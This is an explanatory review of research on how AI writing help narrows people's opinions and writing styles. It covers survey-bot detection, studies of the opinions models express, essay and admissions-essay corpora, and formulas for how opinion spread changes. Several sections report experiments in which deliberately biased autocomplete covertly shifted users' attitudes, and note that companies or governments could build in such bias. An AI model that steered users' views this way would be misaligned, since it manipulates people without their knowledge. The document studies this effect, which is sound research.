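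Checking all of a person's answers together can reveal more AI use than checking each one separately. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent imitate real survey respondents, including their writing style. In a survey on mental health, people typically answered 2 optional questions, while the agent answered 10. Its answers also varied less in length. A detector based on such signs scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.61 for the best existing detectors. But when the researchers set it to wrongly flag 5 percent of human respondents, it caught only 28 percent of the agent's submissions.

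Platforms currently give workers little financial reason to stop using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6 percent of AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same rate as for unassisted ones. Researchers also approved all 60 assisted submissions for which the records showed both an explicit ban on AI and a payment decision. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats. Because a few workers account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across studies as well as checking single answers.

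Deleting every answer suspected of AI use isn't always the right choice. If some groups use AI more than others, as Zhang and colleagues found, this would leave those groups underrepresented. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI answers, 25 excluded at least some of them, and 6 kept some without any special treatment.

Fourteen of the 44 had treated close similarity between different workers' answers as a sign of AI use. This may catch real cases, but it creates a problem if the data are later used to study homogenization. People also give similar answers by coincidence, and if researchers remove those answers too, the remaining sample will look more varied than the people who took part.

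## Opinions written and held after using AI

A survey answer can be bland because a chatbot wrote it, even if the person who submitted it has strong views, so evidence about what people write with AI doesn't by itself show what they believe. Language models could express a narrow range of opinion without narrowing the range their users write, and users could write a narrower range without coming to hold one. For example, a chatbot might give everyone the same argument about immigration, and its users might delete it, or submit it and go on believing what they believed before.

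### Opinions in the models' output

An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, it compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of Americans who had chosen it, overall and in 60 demographic groups.

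Their score depends on how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match the public's answers. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the public splits evenly between the two ends while the model always picks the second answer. Half of the model's probability would have to move one step and the other half two steps, an average of 1.5 steps out of a possible 3, so the score is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5. A model can score badly because its answers are less spread out than the public's, as well as because they lean to one side.

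On most topics, the models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' answers on climate change match Republicans'. Models tuned on human feedback matched the public less closely. A small base model called ada scored 0.822 for similarity to political moderates, while text-davinci-003, a later model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 0.705. The later model also gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved its match with that group only slightly. Models that were liberal overall gave conservative answers about religion.

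Those models are long out of date, and few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on writing opinion essays, which is closer to ordinary use. They collected 1,039 essays by people from 195 debates in the *New York Times* series Room for Debate, and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. They had five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) write 23,381 essays on the same questions.

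Another language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged how far each pair of arguments from the same debate overlapped. When two of the researchers labeled 100 pairs themselves, the model agreed with each of them 93 percent of the time on whether the overlap was substantial. An argument counts as unique if it has no substantial overlap with any other in its group. Larger groups produce more matches, so Kim and colleagues calculated the chance that an argument would have no match in a sample of fixed size:

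**chance of no match = C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)**

Here n is the size of the group, d is the number of other arguments in it that match this one, m is the size of the sample, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, two of the nine human writers argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up on total sterility. If a sample of five writers includes one of them, the chance that it leaves out the other is C(7, 4) ÷ C(8, 4), or 35 ÷ 70, which is 50 percent. The unique rate is the average of these chances over the whole group. All five models made the same argument as those two writers, so the models' unique rate for the debate was zero.

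| *New York Times* debates | Human writers | Models given only the question | Models asked for varied essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main arguments that were unique | 65.3% | 3.4% | 45–82%, depending on the model |
| Supporting reasons that were unique, among essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% | 22.9% |
| Essays taking a strong stance on two-sided questions | 76.1% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

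The gap in the top row is very large, but the comparison makes it look larger than it would be among ordinary writers. Editors invited the human contributors, presumably because each had something different to add. Kim and colleagues also reduced several essays from each model to one representative argument before comparing the five models, which removed any variety within a model. The 3.4 percent therefore shows that models from different companies have nearly the same typical answer, not that five users of one chatbot would almost always get the same argument.

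The right-hand column isn't directly comparable with the middle one either, because it measures variety among essays that a single model wrote in one reply, where it could avoid repeating itself. Even so, asking for variety clearly helped. The varied essays still covered only 50 to 55 percent of the human writers' different arguments. Kim and colleagues found that the essays from all five models together covered 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 percent of those that just one person had made. Missing a human argument doesn't always reduce variety, though, since many of the models' arguments were ones that no human contributor had raised.

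The supporting reasons may matter more for people who already know what they think, because a chatbot can take their side of a debate and still replace their particular reasons with stock ones. In another test, Kim and colleagues gave each model a human writer's main argument, tone and an anonymous biography, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. When the same model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, only 18.4 percent of its supporting reasons were unique, well below the human rate. The human writers tended to cite specific cases, such as Hurricane Sandy, while the models more often cited unnamed research or abstract principles.

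### Opinions in the essays people submit

People can ignore or rewrite what a model gives them, so what they submit may differ from its output. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without it. Twenty-eight of the 55 were light users, who had the model write less than 40 percent of their text and often used it only for information or advice. The other 27 had it write more.

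The light users' essays resembled the unaided ones. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster on a map of embeddings, in an area with no unaided essays. The share of neutral essays was also 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the unaided group. If 30 percent of the unaided essays had been neutral, for example, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.

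Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants with access chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness has more reason to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, although it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

A second part of the study removed that choice. It used 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's revision. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay. As measured by embeddings, the students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in many different directions, while the models' revisions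 changed it more and mostly in the same direction.

Some edits changed the argument. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". After a requested grammar edit, the conclusion was that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages, which turned an objection into advice on adopting the technology. In another essay, a general edit removed the student's list of objections but kept the benefits. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret such changes as a drift toward supporting self-driving cars, but they base this on reading examples rather than counting how many conclusions changed. Embeddings can't show whether this drift occurred, because they also reflect style, and the models changed style even when asked for minimal edits, cutting pronouns by 31 to 56 percent.

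The students also had no chance to reject these edits, unlike the writers in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of ordinary assistants. In its main experiment, 1,501 people in the UK each gave their views on three political proposals by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time.

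About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. With AI help, writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points), but the ratings also became more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities judged. Confidence ratings both rose and converged because writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. The standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5.

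These results seem to contradict the other two studies, in which AI made essays more neutral or weakened their stance. The difference may come from whether the model was given the writer's opinion. Röttger and colleagues always included it. Kim and colleagues gave the models only a question in the test of stance, and some of the heavy users writing about money and happiness may have done much the same. A model may write a balanced essay when it is given no opinion, but state a user's opinion more forcefully than the user would. If so, people who give AI only a question will submit more similar opinions, while people who also give it their view may seem to disagree more but sound more alike in tone.

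Small changes to the instructions don't seem to fix this. Röttger and colleagues told the models to preserve the writer's stance, but this had no significant benefit. Using a program trained on readers' ratings to choose among several drafts cut the exaggeration by about half, but writers then liked the AI text less, partly because it also made them sound less confident and clear.

### Beliefs after writing with a biased assistant

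Writing with an AI that favors one side can also change what the writer believes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and the rest got autocomplete suggestions arguing either that it is good or that it is bad. People who got suggestions were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the suggested side. In a survey afterward, their attitudes had also moved toward that side, by a *d* of 0.22 for the favorable suggestions and 0.19 for the critical ones.

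*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined how this happens by reanalyzing 1,291 of those sessions and interviewing 19 more people while replaying their writing to them. When a writer paused to think, a suggestion appeared, and the writer switched from looking for ideas to judging whether they agreed with it. Many accepted anything they didn't disagree with and then added their own examples. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. People who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it, which kept them on the topic it had raised. Writers still felt in control because they could always delete the text.

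Many of the same researchers ran the newest and largest test. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardized tests in education. One group wrote alone. Another wrote with autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor testing. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which writers could accept with the Tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, to hide the purpose of the study.

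People who wrote with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than a fixed list shown once before the task, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the shift. But comparing autocomplete with the list doesn't isolate the effect of writing with the AI, because people using autocomplete also saw suggestions repeatedly, as they decided what to write.

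About 30 percent of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. These people were not a random group, because they chose not to accept suggestions. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing included a larger share of opponents of testing than the group that wrote alone, so self-selection is less likely to explain their shift toward the AI's side. The shift also fits the interviews, in which people described getting ideas from suggestions and putting them in their own words.

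The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so it could track how each person's views changed. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a writer typed "In my view" and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who used the assistant again moved toward its position, while the views of those who wrote alone did not change.

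About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others right afterward (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). Neither warning reduced the shift in opinions. With 1,097 people divided among four topics and several groups, the study could have missed a small benefit from the warnings, but it should have detected a large one.

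It is still unclear why the attitudes changed. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or have the AI's arguments fresh in mind. The last effect would probably fade fastest, but the experiments measured only short-term effects.

### From a shift to a narrower range

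The range of opinions narrows only if people who are further from the assistant's position move further toward it. If everyone moves by the same amount, the average opinion shifts without the range narrowing.

The simplest model in which this happens has each person move a fixed fraction *k* of the way toward the assistant:

**new opinion = (1 − k) × old opinion + k × assistant's position**

The assistant's contribution is the same for everyone, so it moves the average without affecting the spread. Everything that differs between people is multiplied by 1 − k. In the table, five people start with opinions from 1 to 5, and anyone who moves toward an assistant goes a quarter of the way (k = 0.25). In the bottom row, only the undecided person moves, by one point.

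| | Opinions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Everyone uses an assistant at 4 | 1.75, 2.5, 3.25, 4, 4.75 | 3.25 | 1.06 |
| Everyone uses a neutral assistant at 3 | 1.5, 2.25, 3, 3.75, 4.5 | 3 | 1.06 |
| People use assistants that share their side (at 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5) | 1, 1.75, 3, 4.25, 5 | 3 | 1.49 |
| Only the undecided person moves | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 | 3.2 | 1.47 |

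A *k* of 0.25 is plausible. If people started at 3 on average and the assistant argued for 5, a shift of half a point would be a quarter of the distance. The same half-point shift could come with a narrower spread of opinion, as when everyone uses an assistant that argues for 4, or a wider one, as when only the undecided move. We can't tell which happened from the average effects in these experiments. A neutral assistant could also narrow opinion without changing the average, and an experiment that measured only the average would miss this.

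Some evidence suggests that people move further when they start further from the model's opinion. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants generally changed their opinions more after interacting with a model they disagreed with, as the formula predicts, even though they found models that agreed with them more persuasive. However, people who already agree with a model have less room to move toward it, and a larger average change among those who disagreed doesn't mean that each of them moved the same fraction of the way.

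It might seem obvious that assistants with opposed views would push people apart, but that depends on who uses which. When people get assistants at random, the new variance is:

**(1 − k)² × old variance + k² × variance of the assistants' positions**

Suppose a large group's opinions are spread evenly over the five points. A random half uses an assistant whose opinion is 1, the other half uses one whose opinion is 5, and each person moves a quarter of the way toward their assistant's opinion. The variance falls from 2 to 0.5625 × 2 + 0.0625 × 4, or 1.375, and the standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 1.17. The averages of the two halves move apart, but this adds less variance than is lost as opinions within each half converge. Opposed assistants increase the spread of opinion if people mostly use the one that already agrees with them, as in the table, or if nearly everyone starts with the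 same opinion.

The social media experiment used assistants with opposing views, and the two groups' attitudes ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Bhat and colleagues found a similar pattern in what people wrote. Writers with the favorable assistant concentrated on topics such as global connections, and those with the critical one on topics such as addiction and loneliness. On a map of the sentences' embeddings, each of these groups covered a smaller area than the people who wrote alone. This suggests that the topics people raised narrowed within each group and diverged between the groups, but it doesn't measure the range of their beliefs.

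The formula describes a single session. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* builds on classical averaging models, which repeat this kind of step many times, and lets the shared model change along with its users. The paper is about language, but the arithmetic would be similar for opinions. If the whole effect of each session lasted until the next, three sessions at k = 0.25 would cut the standard deviation to 42 percent of its original size.

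### What this says about ordinary assistants

The experiments that changed people's beliefs used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased. When Jakesch and colleagues simply instructed the model to take one side, its suggestions began to follow the writer's opinion whenever the writer argued strongly for the other side. So the researchers added another hidden instruction just before the writer's last sentence, and 86 percent of the full suggestions they checked then supported the intended side. Without such instructions, autocomplete might reinforce a firm opinion more than it pulls that opinion toward a common one.

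A company or government could still build in this kind of bias, which Naaman called "a very plausible scenario" in a statement that Scientific American quotes. The experiments show that it could work without most users noticing. They don't show how much an assistant shifts people's opinions when nobody has told it which side to take. Its lean would probably be weaker and vary by topic. But people use these assistants repeatedly, and different companies' models typically make much the same arguments.

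In a simulation reported in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a language model instructed to be neutral pulled a group's more extreme views toward a balanced one and weakened the group's tendency to reinforce its own opinions. Giving the model profile information changed the results considerably. The pull toward a balanced view matches the neutral assistant in the table, but simulated people may be easier to sway than real ones.

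Röttger and colleagues provide the best evidence on real people and ordinary assistants, although they tested readers' beliefs, not writers'. Nearly 8,000 people rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further than paragraphs people had written alone. The advantage was 2.87 points where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and was not significant where AI had changed that only slightly. Writers chose which side to argue, so the extra persuasion did not all push in one direction. It could widen the range of opinion if people mainly read their own side, or narrow it if one side used AI much more.

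AI can also change which opinions people encounter. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could switch between discussion groups and some got AI suggestions for their messages. It concludes that AI help can reduce the sorting of people into like-minded groups. One version of the assistant kept messages friendly even in groups whose members disagreed. People in such groups may hear more varied views, whether or not their own views become more alike.

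To test directly whether ordinary assistants make people's opinions more alike, researchers would need to measure opinions, randomly give some people an unmodified assistant, and compare how spread out the opinions are afterward. That takes far more people than detecting a shift in the average. If opinions roughly follow a bell curve and are measured only at the end, researchers using groups of 500, about the size of those in the social media experiment, could reliably detect only a fall in the standard deviation of about 12 percent or more. Detecting a 5 percent fall would take about 3,000 people in each group.

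## Writing in the world before and after ChatGPT

Few experiments can recruit the thousands of people needed to detect a modest change in how varied a group's work is. Collections of real writing are much larger, and the writers often had something at stake and chose for themselves whether to use AI. Because AI use wasn't randomly assigned, researchers compare texts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then try to work out whether AI or something else caused any difference.

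### How a natural experiment on text works

Comparing only the averages before and after ChatGPT's release can suggest an effect where there is none. Suppose a variety score for the stories on a website drops by 2 points every year, from 100 in 2018 to 88 in 2024. The average is 96 for 2018 to 2022 and 89 for 2023 and 2024, so ChatGPT seems to have lowered variety by 7 points, even though the score was already falling at the same rate before its release.

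Researchers can avoid this by including the earlier trend in the model:

**variety = starting level + a × time + b × (1 after the release, 0 before) + c × time since the release**

Here, a is the existing trend, b is any sudden jump at the release, and c is any change in the trend afterward. In the example, a is −2 and both b and c are 0. If AI narrows writing as more people adopt it, the effect should appear mainly in c. Lee and colleagues even count college applications due on January 1, 2023 as pre-ChatGPT writing, because the service had been out for only a month and high demand limited access.

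Comparing writing from before and after ChatGPT can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same years. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) studied 44 years of papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The number of papers grew from 637 in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, and new authors may write differently from established ones with or without AI. The conference had also replaced its page limits with a word limit in 2021. In US college admissions, the same period included the recovery from the pandemic and universities' responses to a Supreme Court ruling against race-conscious admissions.

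Researchers also rarely know who used AI, and the formula from Nguyen and colleagues shows how partial adoption can hide a large effect. If a fifth of writers use AI and the variety among their texts halves, the variety among all the writers' texts can drop by as little as 2 percent.

Some researchers look for words that chatbots favor, but those words change. In CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 1.23. Kosch and colleagues suspect that newer models produce "delve" less often. *Opinion paper*, an article on generative AI and the statistical study of research literature, suggests that authors may also have learned to avoid it. Either way, a fall in "delve" doesn't mean that people stopped using AI.

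*Lexical Diffusion* compared articles in one ophthalmology journal whose authors disclosed AI writing help with articles whose authors did not. Words associated with AI were more common in the discussion sections of articles with a disclosure, while a control set of academic words showed no detectable difference. This supports using AI-associated words as a rough sign of AI help. The gap between articles written with and without AI help could be larger than the one measured, since some authors who disclosed nothing probably used AI too.

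### Stories, local news and research abstracts

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for a narrowing of style in real writing. The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets, but only three of the datasets include writing from both before and after ChatGPT:

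- 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts
- 379,583 local news articles from Patch, a US network of community news sites
- 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work

The researchers scored every text on five measures of writing complexity: the ratio of distinct words to total words (the type-token ratio), the number of words used only once, the entropy of the vocabulary, the chance that two random words were the same, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated the variance of each score across texts, then averaged the five variances. A drop in this average means that the texts became more alike in complexity, though they could still use different words and tell different stories.

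| | Trend in variance before ChatGPT | Jump at the release | Trend afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reddit stories** | No clear trend | None detected | Falling |
| **Patch articles** | Rising slightly | Large drop | Falling |
| **arXiv abstracts** | Falling | None detected | Falling nearly three times as fast |

The downward turn in all three datasets fits gradual adoption of AI. It is clearest on Reddit, which had no obvious earlier decline. The paper also describes an immediate shock, but this appears only in the Patch articles and is the hardest result to attribute to AI. Few reporters could have changed how they wrote within weeks, and the estimated share of AI-written articles on Patch did not predict later changes in variance. Sourati and colleagues suggest that reporters may have picked up AI-influenced norms without using AI themselves, but that would probably take even longer, so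 something other than AI may have changed at Patch.

For the other two datasets, the estimated share of AI-written text did help predict variance better than past variance alone. The evidence for Reddit is more fragile than its very low *p*-value suggests. The model used the previous 20 months to predict each month, so it had 41 parameters to estimate from about 62 months of data, which end only 24 months after ChatGPT's release.

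Text length affects several of these measures, so it could also explain some of the narrowing. If stories became more uniform in length, those scores would vary less even if nothing else about the writing changed.

### The same texts before and after a rewrite

To test AI's effect directly, Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite 1,000 of the Reddit stories and 1,000 of the abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. They used ordinary requests, such as asking the model to rephrase the text or improve its grammar. In the paper's headline result, the variance of writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent. The table gives the changes for two of the requests, calculated from the variances in the paper.

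| Model and request | arXiv abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% | −24% |

The 16 percent drop and the 23 percent rise were not statistically significant, but the other ten of the twelve combinations narrowed significantly. This is good evidence that accepting a model's rewrite usually makes writing more uniform in complexity. However, all three models are old, and the percentages probably overstate the effect of ordinary use because, as in Inoshita and colleagues' study, writers could not reject edits.

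Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewrites kept the original content. The cosine similarity between a text and its rewrite was above 0.95 in 87 percent of cases. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts for similarity of meaning and gave them an average of 2.97 out of 3.

That conclusion conflicts with Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that even requests for grammar edits changed the meaning of student essays. They also examined peer reviews from a recent AI conference, 21 percent of which were AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews put less weight on the research's clarity and significance than human reviews did, and their scores were one point higher on average. Reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may be more lenient anyway, but when it writes a review from scratch, there is no human draft whose content it could preserve.

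A rewrite can also remove clues about the writer. Sourati and colleagues used the other four datasets, which included speeches in Congress, student essays and Facebook posts, to train programs to predict writers' traits from their texts. The programs' accuracy scores were about six percentage points lower on average for rewritten texts. For the age group of members of Congress, the score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from random guessing. The programs' errors on rewritten speeches were also skewed towards classifying the speakers as older, male or Democratic.

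Some of the drop may come from the test itself, because the programs had learned only from original texts. A program trained on rewritten texts might find clues that these programs missed. Some of the lost clues were also weak before the rewriting. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that rewriting weakened. That correlation fell only slightly, from 0.064 to 0.055, but it was no longer statistically significant.

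### College admissions essays

If competition and the wish to stand out prevented narrowing, college admissions essays are where they should do so.

Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, the words became more varied, but the ideas across the sentences of each statement became more alike, and whole statements became more like one another.

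These changes can easily happen together. An applicant writing about a summer spent learning to repair clocks might say, "I was scared, and being scared made me practice." A chatbot's version might mention trepidation, discipline and growth. It repeats no important word, but hundreds of other essays may also move from fear to growth.

Moon and colleagues registered their prediction of this pattern in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked the measures that happened to show an effect. An early version of *Impersonal Statements* covered 83,160 applicants, and a later one covered more than 160,000 essays. The samples probably overlap, so the two versions are not independent confirmations, but the result persisted as more data came in.

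The later version of *Impersonal Statements* reports that further checks ruled out earlier trends and the pandemic as explanations. Other changes are harder to exclude, such as the ruling on race-conscious admissions, which may have affected what applicants wrote about, particularly those from minority groups. Another version of the study, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, found especially large shifts among racial and linguistic minority applicants at the four US universities involved. Heavier AI use in those groups could explain this, but so could a change in the topics they felt free or obliged to discuss.

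Three controlled experiments make the AI explanation more convincing. An opinion column in the Greek newspaper To Vima describes students submitting admissions essays from before 2022, then using AI to revise them or to generate new ones. Both kinds had more varied words but less varied ideas, and were less distinct from other essays. The revised essays stayed more distinct than the generated ones. A court ruling or a change in who applied can't explain a difference between a student's essay and the AI's version of it. The experiments show that AI can cause the pattern, but not how much of the change in real applications came from AI.

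Readers may not notice the loss of diversity. Raters judged essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, even when they considered many essays together, and Moon and colleagues attributed this to the essays' richer vocabulary. Vocabulary is a reasonable clue to originality in human writing, where varied words usually go with varied ideas, but that link was weaker or reversed in AI writing. These findings weaken the argument that people will react against sameness.

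The essays are strong evidence that high stakes do not prevent narrowing. They are weaker evidence of how serious the narrowing is, since a sample this large can detect changes too small for any admissions officer to care about.

Lee and colleagues looked at more superficial features, including vocabulary variety, word length and reading difficulty, in 81,663 applications to one selective US university from the 2019–2020 cycle through 2023–2024. Applications became more alike in these features after 2023. The features changed most among rejected applicants and those who received fee waivers for financial need.

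Lee and colleagues estimated AI use by comparing each essay with earlier human essays and with GPT-4o's essays on the same prompts. A score near 0 meant that an essay resembled the human ones. Even among essays with some sign of AI, only a third scored above 0.13. The measure can't prove that any particular applicant used AI, but the low scores suggest that 2023–2024 was an early stage of adoption, before the heavy use that Isley and colleagues found among master's applicants in 2025.

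### Style and ideas

Moon and colleagues found that the words within an essay became more varied, while Sourati and colleagues found that linguistic differences between texts shrank. Both results can be true because they measure different kinds of variety. The table shows invented type-token ratios for four essays.

| | Type-token ratios | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.0125 |
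| **After AI** | 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |

The four essays now have a more varied vocabulary on average, but they differ far less in how varied it is. Sourati and colleagues found the same pattern in all three of their datasets, where average complexity scores rose after ChatGPT's release and their variance fell. *Opinion paper* attributes most of the increase in complexity in research abstracts to authors who aren't native English speakers. If their abstracts caught up with everyone else's, the average would rise and the spread would shrink, and readers might welcome some of that narrowing.

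The disagreement about ideas is harder to settle. Sourati and colleagues emphasize that AI preserves content, whereas Moon and colleagues find that ideas become more alike even when AI only revises an essay. But the test for preserved content compared each text only with its own rewrite, and a rewrite can stay close to the original while becoming more similar to other people's texts.

When a rewrite has a similarity of 0.95 to its original, their embeddings are about 18 degrees apart. Suppose two students' essays have a similarity of 0.60, or about 53 degrees apart. If AI moves each essay 18 degrees toward the other, the angle between them shrinks to about 17 degrees and their similarity rises to 0.96. Both rewrites would pass as faithful, but the two essays would be almost identical by this measure. Real rewrites would rarely move so directly toward each other, but the example shows that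 a high similarity score between original and rewrite can't rule out convergence of ideas.

The two studies are therefore more compatible than their summaries suggest. Comparing them properly would require measuring how much the ideas in the Reddit stories and abstracts differ from one another, or how much the personal statements vary in complexity.

### News and conference papers

*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) found no clear loss of vocabulary variety in the news. The study compared about 33,000 online articles from 2018 with 29,000 from 2024, drawn at random from 20 English-speaking countries. Two standard measures of vocabulary variety barely changed. A third, based on how many words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive, rose from 214 to 255, while random halves of the same year's articles differed by only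 about 5. Words typical of AI rose from 0.23 to 0.35 percent of the text.

This is evidence against the idea that AI has made journalists' vocabulary poorer, but not against homogenization across articles. All three measures describe the variety of words within each article, so if a hundred newspapers published the same richly worded report, every copy would score well. Fitterer and colleagues suspect that their measures are unsuited to the question and propose tracking the decline of rare and regional words instead. They also expected news to contain little AI text, because it has editorial standards and professional journalists.

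By contrast, *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found that vocabulary in essays from an online course became less varied by one measure. The average type-token ratio fell from 0.617 before ChatGPT to 0.577 at least a year after its release, while "delve" and "foster" became about ten times as common. Longer essays alone could explain the drop in the ratio, but the result is still a reason not to assume that AI always makes the words within a text more varied.

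Kosch and colleagues' analysis of CHI has the longest baseline, with 14,262 full papers from 1982 to 2026. This let them compare the change between the 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 conferences with 37 earlier changes of the same kind. A measure of vocabulary variety that text length doesn't distort rose by 19 percent, the largest increase in the conference's history. Words also got longer and papers became harder to read, but sentence lengths within a paper varied as much as before.

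The writing clearly changed. Using only common grammatical words, such as "of" and "while", a program could pick out the newer of two papers from either side of 2024 about 86 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for papers from either side of 2014. Since these words are almost unrelated to a paper's subject, the growing number of papers about AI can't easily explain the difference. But a new style can spread through a field without making its papers more alike.

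The most direct test of similarity between papers measured the share of four-word sequences that occurred in at least two of them. This share averaged 0.39 percent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 percent in 2026. Generative AI is an unlikely cause of the rise, because authors submitted the 2021 papers in September 2020, and the first papers they could have written with ChatGPT appeared in 2024. AI may have helped keep the share high for a while, but then one would expect it to rise in 2026 rather than fall.

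An earlier version of this measurement wrongly showed shared phrasing declining in recent years. When Kosch and colleagues looked at the phrases, they found they had been measuring how the publisher formatted its files. Many of the most common phrases came from the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 sampled papers from 2020 but in only 6 percent of papers from 2019.

Kosch and colleagues' evidence supports the conclusion that AI did not make the vocabulary of CHI papers poorer and had no lasting effect on how often the papers shared short phrases. They go further and say their findings contradict the claim that language models shrink linguistic diversity, but they did not test whether the papers became more alike in complexity, as Sourati and colleagues did with abstracts, or in ideas. Hao and colleagues found that AI-assisted research covers a narrower range of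 scientific topics, but much of the AI in that study predates chatbots.

### Traces of a writer's first language

Writers who learned English as a second language often keep some habits from their first. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested whether these habits are disappearing from research abstracts. They trained language models to recognize eight language backgrounds, including Japanese, French, and British and American English, then tested the models on 1,200 abstracts about language technology, 50 for each background in each of three periods.

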